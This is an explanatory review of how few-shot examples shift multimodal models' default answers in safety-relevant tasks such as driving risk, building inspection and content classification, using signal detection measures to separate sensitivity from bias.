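# Few-shot examples in multimodal models: when they help or harm safety-relevant decisions, and the role of prior bias

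## Examples, default answers and safety-relevant decisions

A multimodal model (also called a VLM, LMM or MLLM) is a large AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models can read X-rays, screen posts for hateful content, inspect damaged buildings and answer questions about traffic scenes. A developer can adapt one to a job like these without retraining it, which would change its weights (the numbers set during training). Instead, the developer places a few solved cases in the prompt before the real one. Researchers call this in-context learning.

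Solved examples often help models, but not always. In *Drive-P2D*, a benchmark of 6,650 driving questions, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw some models lose accuracy with one example and regain part of it with more. They suspect that a few examples can pull answers "toward example priors". This leaves open whether examples improve a model's judgment or only shift its default answer.

### What the model receives

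In one question, Tang and colleagues show a model a photograph from a car's front camera and ask, "If you speed up, what level of risk will be faced?" The options are "Absolutely safe", "Moderate risk" and "Extreme risk". A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction (reason from the visual evidence, pick one option, give its letter in a fixed format), followed by the photograph, the question and the options.

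A 2-shot prompt opens with the same instruction, followed by two solved cases. The first might be a photograph of an empty motorway at noon, with the question, the three options and the answer "Absolutely safe". The second might be a photograph of a child stepping off the kerb, with the same question and options and the answer "Extreme risk". The model then gets the query, which is the case it has to decide, such as a wet street with a van stopped ahead. The query includes the question and the options but no answer. Each solved case is one shot, so a 5-shot prompt has five. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) used much the same layout for skin lesions and chest X-rays.

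The two examples show what an answer should look like, and they may show where "moderate" ends and "extreme" begins. They also show how often each answer occurs and which one came last, neither of which is relevant to the wet street. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a study of a multimodal model that inspects buildings after earthquakes, Zhou (2026) put two worked examples in the prompt because the model did not reliably follow the required format without them. Zhou chose buildings with different safety ratings so that the examples would teach the format without biasing the answers.

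### What makes a decision safety-relevant

The decisions at issue here have a closed set of answers, and the two ways of getting them wrong do not cost the same. A model can miss a danger, or it can raise a false alarm. A car that brakes for nothing annoys the driver behind; a car that fails to brake may kill someone. Zhou makes the same point about buildings, where a missed hazard can cost far more than a needless inspection. (The balance is less lopsided elsewhere. A chatbot that refuses harmless requests all day is also failing at its job.)

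Dangerous cases are also usually rare. Tang and colleagues had two annotators rate each scene's risk from 1 to 5, where 5 means a near-collision, and classed scenes with an average of 4 or more as high-risk. They note that such scenes are scarce, but still drew about 1,600 questions, roughly a quarter of their total, from them.

The base rate is the share of cases for which a given answer is correct. A benchmark's builders set this rate, so it need not match the rate in practice. In the skin test of Xu and colleagues, a quarter of the lesions are malignant, and half of their chest X-rays are labelled as showing a collapsed lung. In Zhou's test set, 37 of 65 buildings are unsafe.

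### Where a lean comes from

A model usually leans toward some answers before the evidence in the query image has any say. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, separate leans that come from the examples from leans that belong to the model itself. It helps to split the model's own leans again, into those that come from training and those that depend on how someone words the question, because a developer can reword a question in a minute and cannot redo the training. (The split is a little artificial, since a model's reaction to wording also comes from training.)

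Training can bias a model towards one answer even when no answer is more likely to be right. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), every language model tested initially favoured heads, and larger models were no less biased. With images, this bias can override what is plainly visible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, give the example of a peacock with three legs. Asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "2". In the paper's terms, "2" is the prior answer, which a regularity in the training data favours, and "3" is the grounded answer, which the image supports. For an ordinary peacock the two answers are the same, so a correct answer does not show whether the model counted the legs.

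How a question and its options are written also biases the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked text models whether a human or an AI had written a passage. With one model and one set of short messages, the share of "AI" answers was 89% with the two options in one order and 0% in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that a model choosing between "good" and "atrocious" will favour "good" because it is the more common word. They add that long labels are at a disadvantage because a label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so each extra piece lowers it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked text models whether using a tool was a wise choice, then reversed the question so that "No" meant going ahead. In four of 16 models, a bias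 towards the word "No" accounted for most of what had looked like caution.

The examples in a prompt can also bias a model's answers. The standard description of this is *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which studied OpenAI's GPT-3, a text model now many generations old, and named two tendencies. Majority-label bias is the tendency to give the most common answer among the examples. With a single example, that is the example's own answer, and the paper traced frequent drops in accuracy between zero and one shot to the model repeating it. Recency bias is the tendency to favour the answer that appears near the end of the prompt. The two biases can conflict. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small GPT-3 model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

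How much of this carries over to current multimodal models is partly unresolved. Xu and colleagues found majority-label bias in commercial multimodal models. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) describes models copying the last example's answer and, when the examples resemble the query, doing no better than a majority vote among them. But Tan and colleagues found the reverse of recency bias in two Qwen2.5 text models, whose answers moved away from the labels they had just received, so examples don't always bias answers in the same direction. It seems fairly clear that examples can still bias answers in 2026. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), five examples were meant to teach a model which of several conflicting cues in an image to follow, but they either had almost no effect or induced a strong bias regardless of the cue they were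 meant to teach.

### A rule for the decision

A simple sum puts these pieces together. Take the probability the model gives to "danger", divide it by the probability of "no danger", and take the natural logarithm. The result is the log-odds of danger. Zero means fifty-fifty, +1 means about 73% and +2 about 88%; negative values mirror these. Then:

log-odds of "danger" = evidence in the image + prior bias + shift from the examples

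The model answers "danger" when the sum is above zero. Prior bias here covers both training and wording, and any term can be negative. (For the driving question, let "danger" stand for moderate or extreme risk.)

The sum has a basis in Bayes' rule, where the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used this addition to model in-context learning. Their model's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities that text models gave.

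Treating a change in prior as a single number added to the log-odds is an approximation. Laubrock tested it by telling models that 20% of the passages came from an AI, and then that 80% did. In response to this change, an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of every passage. Models without post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant) added too little, between 0.18 and 1.40, but added nearly the same amount to every passage. Five of the six post-trained models added too much, and the amount varied considerably from passage to passage. A real shift may therefore be less uniform than the single number used below implies.

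Here are five invented scenes. The prior bias is −1.0, a lean toward "no danger", and the examples contribute a shift of +0.8.

| Scene | Truth | Evidence | Sum without examples | Sum with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | danger | +3.0 | +2.0, right | +2.8, right |
| Child half hidden by a van | danger | +0.6 | −0.4, missed danger | +0.4, right |
| Plastic bag blowing across | harmless | +0.4 | −0.6, right | +0.2, false alarm |
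| Pedestrian waiting on the pavement | harmless | −0.5 | −1.5, right | −0.7, right |
| Empty road | harmless | −2.5 | −3.5, right | −2.7, right |

With the examples, the model correctly calls the child a danger but wrongly calls the plastic bag one too, so its accuracy is four out of five with or without them. A shift of +0.5 would make all five answers right, while a shift of −2.5 would make the model miss even the pedestrian in the lane. None of these shifts makes it read the pictures any better. The child's evidence stays 0.2 above the bag's, and only the threshold for saying "danger" moves. Zhao and colleagues saw this in a real model, GPT-3. One of their prompts led it to call far too many reviews positive, but raising the cut-off from a probability of 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time.

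### Base rates, and why accuracy is not enough

Such a shift can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many scenes are like the half-hidden child and how many are like the plastic bag. Suppose that 40% of dangerous scenes are like the child, 20% of harmless scenes are like the bag, and the rest are easy. In a test of 1,000 scenes, half of them dangerous, the model without examples misses 200 dangers and scores 80%. With examples, it misses none but raises 100 false alarms and scores 90%. If only 50 of the 1,000 scenes are dangerous, the model without examples misses 20 dangers and scores 98%. With examples, it misses none but raises 190 false alarms and scores 81%.

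The same shift therefore raises accuracy by ten points on one test and lowers it by seventeen on the other. In general, the change in accuracy is the share of scenes that are dangerous times the rise in the share of dangers caught, minus the share of scenes that are harmless times the rise in the false alarm rate. With these numbers, the gain and the loss cancel out when a third of the scenes are dangerous.

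The drop from 98% to 81% might still be worthwhile. It comes with 20 caught dangers and 190 false alarms, which is a good exchange if missing a danger is more than nine and a half times as bad as raising a false alarm, as is very likely on a road. A designer may therefore want a lean toward "danger", but it is a problem when nobody chose it and it changes with the choice of examples.

Accuracy does not show any of this because it adds both kinds of error together. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) notes that a model that always says "Yes" when asked whether two photographs show the same animal scores 50% on an even mix of matching and non-matching pairs. In a subtler case from Dong and colleagues, two text models had to decide when to call an external tool, and their balanced accuracies (the average of the scores on should-call and should-not-call cases) were 0.65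 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even where it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. When Dong and colleagues pushed models toward acting, accuracy rose in those that had initially tended not to act and fell in those that had initially tended to act.

Zhou's building inspection results show how this can affect safety. The published system had a reported accuracy of 66%. Zhou rebuilt it and found that it flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings, and no others. At the same rates, in a town where one building in twenty is unsafe, the system would be about 96% accurate on the question "unsafe or not?" while still missing nearly three-quarters of the unsafe buildings.

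The remedy is to count the errors separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous cases that the model calls dangerous, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that it calls dangerous. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, turns the pair into two more telling numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones, and zero means it can't distinguish them at all. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it answers "danger", and a positive value means it is biased against that answer. Zhou's system had a d′ of 1.52 and a c of 1.35, so it could tell the buildings apart moderately well but was strongly biased against classifying one as dangerous.

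An ideal uniform shift changes c and leaves d′ alone, whereas examples that improved the model's judgment would raise d′. Real shifts are a little less clean. In Laubrock's experiment, the stated share of AI passages changed c a lot and d′ slightly, in no consistent direction. The two outcomes are still different enough to look for, but many studies of few-shot prompting report only accuracy, so readers have to infer the difference from other clues.

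Researchers have used several methods to study how examples and default answers affect safety-relevant decisions. Some studies of driving, content moderation and refusal vary the number of examples while keeping the questions fixed. Others change the labels on the examples, use images that contradict patterns learned in training, or compare ways of choosing and ordering examples. Other work develops theoretical accounts, takes measurements inside the models, or tests calibration, which adjusts a model's answer probabilities to cancel a known bias.

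## A driving test with zero, one, two and five examples

Drive-P2D tests models on the same questions and varies only the number of solved examples that come first (zero, one, two or five). A team from Zhejiang University and the University of Hong Kong published it in January 2026, originally as AutoDriDM. Its tables cover eleven models, six tasks and a separate set of dangerous scenes, which is enough detail to work out where a change in accuracy came from. But the tables report only accuracies, so readers must infer the models' answers from them.

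### Six tasks and a strict scoring rule

The 6,650 questions are about 1,295 photographs from forward-facing car cameras. Tang and colleagues gathered the photographs from three public driving collections, recorded in the United States, Singapore and the area around Karlsruhe in Germany, and removed near-duplicates. Two experienced drivers separately answered every question, and a third person settled disagreements.

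| Task | What the model has to decide | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Object-1 | Which object matters most to the driver | one |
| Object-2 | What state a named object is in, such as the colour of a traffic light | one |
| Scene-1 | The weather and the light | one or more |
| Scene-2 | Special conditions, such as roadworks or an accident | one or more |
| Decision-1 | The best action | one |
| Decision-2 | How risky a given action would be | one |

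For Decision-1, the published template lists six actions: drive straight, slow down or make an emergency stop, turn left, turn right, change lanes, and stay still. Decision-2 is the question about speeding up, which has three levels of risk.

In the Scene tasks, a model gets full credit for exactly the right set of options, partial credit for an incomplete set, and zero if it picks any wrong option. For a rainy street at noon, the right answer is "Daytime" and "Rain". A model that picks only "Daytime" gets partial credit, while one that picks "Daytime", "Rain" and "Heavy fog" gets zero, even though it picked both correct options.

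Two of the eleven models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, are closed, meaning their makers do not release the weights. The other nine are open models from the Gemma, Llama, LLaVA, Phi and Qwen families. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights, so Qwen 72B is about ten times as large as Qwen 7B. Tang and colleagues say they ran each setup twice and averaged the results.

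### What happens to the average score

The average over the six tasks, in per cent, moves in several different ways as examples are added:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 57.33 | 59.31 | 60.25 | 60.87 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 57.36 | 59.60 | 58.55 | 59.98 |
| Gemma 4B | 34.10 | 38.87 | 35.17 | 37.65 |
| Gemma 27B | 46.78 | 46.88 | 47.22 | 47.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.84 | 63.28 | 63.88 | 63.45 |
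| LLaVA 72B | 53.36 | 52.05 | 52.59 | 54.50 |
| Phi 6B | 51.89 | 48.40 | 51.40 | 51.97 |
| Llama 90B | 56.35 | 49.19 | 52.76 | 55.14 |
| LLaVA 7B | 45.01 | 38.42 | 41.01 | 42.84 |
| Qwen 7B | 50.00 | 42.91 | 46.16 | 47.20 |
| Llama 11B | 49.55 | 31.36 | 28.88 | 28.60 |

Seven of the eleven models do worse with one example than with none. Six of those seven regain at least a little by five examples, but only two of them, LLaVA 72B and Phi, end up above their zero-example scores. Qwen 7B loses seven points with one example and then regains more than half of them, while Llama 11B loses 18 points with one example and keeps falling. Qwen 72B improves with each increase in the number of examples, and Gemma 27B hardly changes.

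Tang and colleagues observe that the gains are mostly in the larger models. But Gemma 4B, the smallest of the eleven, finishes three and a half points up, and Llama 90B finishes about one point down.

These averages are a poor guide to driving decisions, because most of the change in them comes from the two Scene tasks. With one example, Qwen 7B drops from 65.16% to 41.38% on weather and light and from 33.60% to 14.07% on special conditions, but its scores on both Decision tasks rise, by four points on actions and half a point on risk ratings. In each of the six open models whose average falls with one example, the Scene tasks account for at least three-quarters of the net loss.

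Between zero and five examples, Qwen 72B gains ten points on Scene-1 and eleven on Scene-2, but loses about one point on Decision-1 and almost nothing on Decision-2. So the model that seems to learn most steadily from examples makes no better driving decisions with them. On high-risk scenes, its risk ratings get worse, falling from 45.87% to 40.46%.

The Scene losses are unlikely to be failures of perception. Llama 11B scores 87.00% on weather and light with no examples and 22.29% with one, and adding an example can't have removed its ability to recognize night. Its score on special conditions falls from 18.37% to 0.07%, so nearly every answer either contained a wrong option or was unreadable to the scorer. The scoring rule makes such a drop easy. If the example's answer has two letters and the model then gives two letters every time, it will score zero on every question with only one correct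 letter.

Tang and colleagues found similar behavior in a separate comparison of InternVL models of different sizes. The 38-billion-weight version sorted the Scene-2 options into categories such as lighting and weather and treated one choice from each as required, even where none applied. Examples can also correct this kind of behavior. Gemma 4B scores 0.89% on Scene-2 without examples and 21.25% with one, and this gain accounts for most of the rise in its average. The average therefore seems to measure mainly how well the examples conveyed the answer format.

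A Bayesian account of the one-shot dip may still hold for other tasks, but Drive-P2D's averages are weak evidence for it. The two Decision tasks are better evidence because each answer is a single letter, so a model can't lose credit by selecting too many options.

### The closed models on high-risk scenes

With no examples, GPT-4.1 has the best high-risk score of any model on Decision-1, at 71.75%. It scores 59.32% with one example and 63.84% with five. Gemini-2.5-Pro starts at 77.40% on the high-risk risk ratings and stays at that level with one example, but falls to 60.45% with two. The averages over all tasks and scenes largely hide these drops. GPT-4.1's average falls by a point and a half, and Gemini's rises.

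The percentages can be turned back into numbers of scenes. Every high-risk Decision score of the two closed models matches a whole number out of 177, and every score on all scenes matches a whole number out of 655. That is about half of the roughly 1,300 questions in each Decision task, so the closed models probably answered only half of them. (Averages of two runs would often land on a half. None of these do, so either the two runs agreed or there was only one.)

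On this reading, GPT-4.1 chose the right action in 127 of 177 high-risk scenes without examples and in 105 with one example. On the other 478 scenes, its correct choices rose from 246 to 249, so the whole loss came from the high-risk scenes. A shift from "slow down" to driving on would produce this loss, but that shift alone should also have gained more than three scenes where driving on was correct. GPT-4.1 may instead have judged the high-risk scenes less well.

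Gemini's losses are spread more evenly. Between zero and two examples, its correct ratings fall from 137 to 107 on high-risk scenes and from 224 to 193 on the rest. A change in its default answer could still be responsible, because with three risk levels a model can shift towards one that is often wrong for both kinds of scene.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain either fall. If the two GPT-4.1 scores came from separate samples of 177 scenes, the standard error of their difference would be about five points, and the observed difference is more than twelve. Gemini's fall is about three and a half standard errors. Both models saw the same scenes each time, which should make chance differences smaller. But the high-risk table allows 198 comparisons between no examples and some examples, so picking out the largest changes will turn up a few flukes. Gemini's rise on high-risk actions with one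 example, from 63.84% to 65.54%, is a difference of three scenes, and changes that small deserve no weight.

### Three models with the same pair of scores

The smaller open models show the clearest sign of a changed default. On Decision-1, adding one example lowers LLaVA 7B's accuracy from 41.40% to 34.34% over all scenes but raises it from 21.37% to 65.34% on high-risk scenes. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the example's effect.

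Two other models end up with almost the same results. The last column below is an estimate for scenes that are not high-risk, assuming that high-risk scenes make up 27% of the task, as they do in the closed models' counts.

| Model | Examples | All scenes | High-risk scenes | Other scenes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0 | 41.40 | 21.37 | 49 |
| LLaVA 7B | 1 | 34.34 | 65.34 | 23 |
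| Llama 11B | 0 | 41.84 | 37.70 | 43 |
| Llama 11B | 1 | 34.12 | 65.34 | 23 |
| Phi 6B | 0 | 44.58 | 26.36 | 51 |
| Phi 6B | 5 | 34.34 | 64.78 | 23 |

Without examples, the three models' scores differ by as much as 16 points on the high-risk scenes. With examples, they differ by at most about half a point on those scenes and about a quarter of a point over all scenes.

If a model answers "slow down or make an emergency stop" to every photograph, its accuracy is the share of photographs for which that answer is correct, however well or badly the model sees. That share will be much higher among dangerous scenes than among ordinary ones, since danger is usually a reason to brake. Near-constant "slow down" answers would produce the results in the table if braking is right in about 34% of all scenes and 65% of high-risk ones.

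In the log-odds sum, the examples would have added a shift toward braking so large that the evidence in the picture could rarely outweigh it. The model would then brake in nearly every scene, whether or not braking was needed.

This is an inference, because Tang and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer. Counting those answers would settle the matter. Their public release includes the answer key and the danger rating for every question, so anyone can do part of the check without running a model, by counting how often "slow down" is correct. If the shares are near 34% and 65%, the inference is very likely right, and if they aren't, it is wrong. The release has no model outputs, so confirming the inference would still require running the models again or getting the original answers from the team.

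Eleven models, each tested with four different numbers of examples, give 44 such pairs of scores. With that many, two pairs might well fall close together by chance, but a third in the same spot is harder to explain by chance.

A separate test supports the idea that these three models rely heavily on default answers. Tang and colleagues collected 60 pairs of photographs that look almost alike and asked for the best action in each. LLaVA 7B was right on 44.64% of single photographs, so it would get both right in about 20% of pairs if its successes on the two were independent. It got both right in none. Llama 11B and Phi each got both right in 1.79% of pairs, and these three are the only models whose shortfall passed the stricter of the paper's two significance thresholds. A model that gives the same answer to both photographs will always fail a pair whose right answers differ. Tang and colleagues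 attribute the shortfall to irrelevant features that the photographs share. A model that responds to the shared street and sky will also answer both photographs alike.

Most of the other models show a weaker form of the same shift. Nine of the eleven score higher on high-risk actions with one example than with none. Five of those nine (both Llamas, both LLaVAs and Phi) lose 4 to 8 points over all scenes but gain 7 to 44 on the high-risk ones. The simplest explanation is that they brake more. GPT-4.1 shifts the other way with the same prompt format.

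LLaVA 7B's results with five examples are more encouraging. It scores 49.90% over all scenes and 50.25% on high-risk ones, both higher than with no examples. A model that picked at random, scene by scene, between LLaVA 7B's zero-shot and one-shot answers could also reach 50% on high-risk scenes, but it would score only about 37% overall. The photographs must therefore have affected LLaVA 7B's answers with five examples, and it was not just switching at random between two defaults.

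It is unclear whether the examples taught the model to see more. A model that nearly always drives straight on makes almost no use of what it can see, so a better threshold could let it act on differences it could already detect, as with the half-hidden child and the plastic bag. Accuracy on two overlapping sets of scenes isn't enough to tell this apart from better judgment.

### The same pattern in the risk ratings

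Tang and colleagues single out Decision-2 when they suggest that a few examples pull answers towards those examples. On this task, Gemma 4B and Phi score almost the same with five examples. Gemma 4B scores 46.14% over all scenes and 65.68% on high-risk scenes, and Phi scores 46.09% and 65.14%.

These two models also nearly match with no examples, where Gemma 4B scores 30.66% and 36.34% and Phi scores 30.72% and 35.48%. Both seem to have switched default answers, presumably from "Moderate risk" to "Extreme risk".

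The high-risk scores offer a rough test of this guess. In a scene that two people have rated as dangerous, speeding up is hardly ever "Absolutely safe", so nearly every correct answer should be "Moderate risk" or "Extreme risk". The share of scenes where "moderate" is right and the share where "extreme" is right should therefore add up to almost 100%. For Phi the two high-risk scores add up to 100.6%, and for Gemma 4B to 102.0%. Perfectly constant answers could not exceed 100%, so there must have been some variation, but the fit is close. (It does depend on most of the questions being about speeding up, as in the published template.)

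If the guess is right, Gemma 27B's apparent stability in the table of averages may not be a strength. Its ratings stay between 30% and 32% over all scenes and between 35% and 39% on high-risk scenes, whatever the number of examples. Perhaps the model rated nearly every scene "moderate", and the examples did not change that.

Examples shifted LLaVA 7B's ratings more easily, but the shift had almost disappeared by five examples. Its high-risk ratings go from 27.37% with no examples to 61.82% with one, 50.87% with two and 27.99% with five. This return is easy to explain if the model's default follows the answers in the prompt, because a new set of examples brings a new mix of answers. If the model had instead learned from the first example how dangerous speeding up can be, the rate should have stayed high.

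Other models' scores fell too. Between one and two examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen 72B and both LLaVA models each lost 11 to 17 points on the high-risk ratings. Four models from three developers are unlikely to have all become worse at judging risk at the same point by chance. The two-example prompt probably contained something that pushed them all in the same direction, such as an example with a low-risk answer.

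### What else could produce these numbers

The largest gap in the evidence is that Tang and colleagues do not say how they chose the examples, what answers the examples gave, or whether they used the same ones for every query. If the answer in the single Decision-1 example was "slow down", the small models may have repeated it, which would be majority-label bias. If the example had another answer, the models must have shifted to "slow down" for a different reason, perhaps because a worked driving problem led them to treat the task as more dangerous.

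The near-constant answers are a small clue to whether the models were copying their examples. Copying produces a constant answer only when the example's answer stays the same from query to query. So either Drive-P2D used a fixed example (or several with the same answer), or the models were not copying. An experiment that changes the labels but keeps the same photographs could tell these cases apart, but Drive-P2D did not include one.

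A model shown the same example with every query might give a constant answer even if it isn't copying the label, because it might answer about the example photograph instead of the query. If it keeps answering about the child in the example, it will say "slow down" every time, regardless of its prior about driving. A table of accuracies would not distinguish this error from a shifted default. Such a model needs help telling the photographs apart, and correcting its answer probabilities would not address the cause.

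The option letters could also bias the answers. In the published template, "slow down" is option B for Decision-1, and "Extreme risk" is option C for Decision-2. If the order never changes, a bias towards braking looks the same as a bias towards the letter B. Shuffling the options would separate them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may bias models towards particular answers.

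Broken formatting probably explains much of the collapse on the Scene tasks, but it can't explain the rise on high-risk actions, where LLaVA 7B went from 21% to 65%. Unreadable answers count as wrong in dangerous and safe scenes alike, so they can't raise a score. The only exception would be if the scoring script fills in a default letter when it finds no valid answer, which the team could easily rule out.

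Llama 11B may have had several problems at once. Its accuracy at identifying the most important object fell from 58.67% with no examples to 23.54% with two. With five examples, its Decision-1 scores were 26.94% and 51.15%, well below what it would apparently have scored by always braking. A changed default doesn't explain these results. Something in the longer prompt seems to have disrupted the model more generally.

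Drive-P2D's instruction asks models to write out their reasoning before they choose a letter. If the solved examples showed only a letter, models may have copied that format and skipped the reasoning. Part of the drop would then come from less reasoning rather than from the content of the examples. The published instructions do not make clear whether this happened, but adding written reasoning to the examples would be an easy way to test it.

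Finally, the choice of examples adds randomness that neither rerunning the same prompt nor adding more questions can reduce. If the whole one-shot test used the same example, a different photograph might have produced a different dip or none. Repeating the test with, say, twenty different examples per model would show how much of the pattern comes from giving the model one example and how much depends on which example it is.

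Judging by the Decision-1 and Decision-2 scores together, the examples probably shifted the default answer of a few small models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse on dangerous scenes when given examples, but the evidence doesn't identify the cause.

### Newer models without examples

Newer models have superseded all eleven, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) provides more recent evidence on whether open models still have strong defaults when they make driving decisions. It tested five of them without solved examples. Each of the 20,151 questions in its benchmark, DriveAnswer, appears twice, once with enough camera views to answer it and once with some crucial evidence removed, when the right response is to abstain.

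One part of DriveAnswer consists of questions about whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. Fixed rules determine the correct answer from how near other road users are and how they move, with thresholds of 8 metres for stopping and 20 metres for slowing. A manual check of 60 cases agreed with the rules in 57. Of the 161 test questions, the correct answer is "slow" for 124, "stop" for 27 and "proceed" for 10. A program that always answers "slow" would therefore score 77.02%, compared with 16.77% for always answering "stop" and 6.21% for always answering "proceed".

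All five models scored below the program that always answers "slow":

| Model | Accuracy with enough evidence (%) | Correct answers out of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.35 | 102 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.78 | 56 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18.63 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.66 | 22 |
| Molmo2-ER | 6.21 | 10 |

Molmo2-ER got ten answers right, exactly as many as it would by always answering "proceed", so it may have done that. This inference is of the same kind as the one about "slow down" in Drive-P2D, but weaker because it rests on one score instead of several that agree. If it is right, the model would drive on in all 27 scenes where it should stop.

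Accuracy alone does not show which answer Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B lean towards. Even if all 30 of Gemma's correct answers were "slow", it missed 94 of the 124 scenes where slowing was right, and since it never abstained, it must have chosen "proceed" or "stop" in those. A general failure to perceive the scenes does not explain these errors, because Gemma correctly answered 76% of DriveAnswer's questions about whether something was moving and 70% of its questions about spatial relations.

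Removing the evidence made the defaults more obvious. With the earlier and later frames gone, four of the five models never abstained from a driving decision, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B abstained in 2.48% of cases. Gemma-4-12B abstained correctly in 69% of cases across the other kinds of question, so it had the option and knew how to use it. (To be fair to the models, a driver who can't see enough doesn't get to abstain either, and slowing down would be a sensible response. The benchmark counts it as a failure.)

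Nguyen and colleagues then trained two of the models on the benchmark's own questions, a much stronger intervention than putting examples in a prompt. On driving decisions with enough evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 13.66% to 75.78% under one training method and 76.40% under another. Gemma-4-12B reached 63.35% and 67.70%. Even after these large gains, neither model did better than it would have by always answering "slow", which was the answer to 79% of the driving decisions in the training set.

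The trained models abstained nearly every time the evidence was missing, so they did learn something about when to answer. It is much less certain how much they learned about choosing between "slow" and "stop". In a separate request, the team asked the models to locate the relevant road users. Qwen3-VL-8B's best score for deciding correctly, abstaining when it should and locating every relevant road user was 13.66%. Because the request was separate, a failure to locate road users doesn't prove that the decision was a guess, but the low score gives little reason to credit the model with careful judgment.

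A few solved examples could plausibly help with this task by showing the model the boundaries between "proceed", "slow" and "stop", which it cannot determine from a photograph alone. They could also just teach it to answer "slow". Accuracy would rise in either case because 77% of the correct answers are "slow", so distinguishing the two effects would require separate scores for each answer.

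## Tests with and without examples in content moderation, refusal and general image tasks

In Drive-P2D, answer format explained most of the change in average scores, and a few small models seemed to swap one default answer for another. These findings may not be specific to driving. Other researchers have run the same kind of test on everyday photographs, hateful memes and requests that a model should refuse.

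A test with and without examples measures the net effect of a particular prompt. It can't show why the effect occurred, because examples add an answer format, labels, a longer prompt and often extra images all at once. If a study reports misses and false alarms separately, readers can still calculate the sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c.

### Everyday images

Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *FEWMMBENCH*, on 26 open-weight models from six families, with up to 9 billion parameters. The benchmark has 3,250 multiple-choice questions in nine tasks, such as counting objects, naming a colour or working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each question, they picked the eight most similar solved examples from a separate pool and drew others at random for comparison. Each model answered with zero, four and eight examples.

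Three of the models were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Four random examples raised the average score of Qwen2-VL-7B from 36% to 79%, Qwen2-VL-2B from 18% to 62%, and xGen-MM from 16% to 38%. No question has more than four options, so random guessing would score at least 25%. The models that scored 16% and 18% without examples must often have given answers that the scoring script couldn't read. With examples, Qwen2-VL-7B came within about a point of its instruction-tuned version, so it could probably already answer most of the questions and needed the examples to show it the answer format.

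The other 23 models were instruction-tuned, as is nearly every model that a developer would put to work. Four random examples raised the average of 11 of them, lowered it for 11 and left one unchanged. The changes ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 6.7, with a mean gain of 0.4. Families tended to move together: all four tuned Qwen models gained, while both Phi models and both LLaVA models lost. So the mixed results in Drive-P2D look fairly ordinary. (Similar examples were no better than random ones. They gave a lower score in 15 of the 26 models.)

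Dogan and colleagues also added written reasoning to the examples. With four similar examples, reasoning lowered the average score of 16 models and raised it for ten, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which went from 83.9% to 84.5%. No change exceeded two and a half points. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning made every model worse. Increasing the number of worked examples from four to eight did more harm, lowering the scores of 25 of the 26 models. InternVL2.5-4B fell from 70% to 46%.

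Length is an obvious possible cause, but the model-written reasoning in the examples also had faults. Three annotators checked 450 samples and judged the final answer correct in only 82%. At that rate, a prompt with eight worked examples contains one or two wrong answers on average. Some models also reasoned correctly about the query but then gave a wrong answer, which Dogan and colleagues suspect came from the earlier examples.

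The size of the effect also depends on how researchers obtain the model's answer. On common-sense questions, examples barely improved the answers that Idefics2-8B wrote. But when Dogan and colleagues compared the likelihoods the model gave to each option, examples raised its accuracy to over 90%.

### Hundreds of examples

An older study, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024), found much larger gains with much longer prompts. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now long out of date, on 14 datasets with up to almost 2,000 examples in the prompt. On the ten classification datasets, each model scored an average of 17 points higher with the best number of examples than with none.

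Most of that gain came after the first few examples. When Gemini sorted skin lesions into seven categories, its accuracy rose from 33% to 56%, but the first seven examples contributed only about seven of those 23 points. For eye diseases, the first 20 examples contributed about two of 29 points. GPT-4o often got sharply worse before it got better, so a developer who tested only a handful of examples might well have concluded that examples hurt. On photographs of pets, its best score was 11 points above its score without examples, yet the trend line that Jiang and colleagues fitted to its results sloped downward.

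The 17-point figure is slightly inflated because it uses the number of examples that scored best on the test itself. In one task, predicting whether a drug binds to its target, both models started at about 50% on a yes-or-no question and peaked at about 55%, a gain that could come from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

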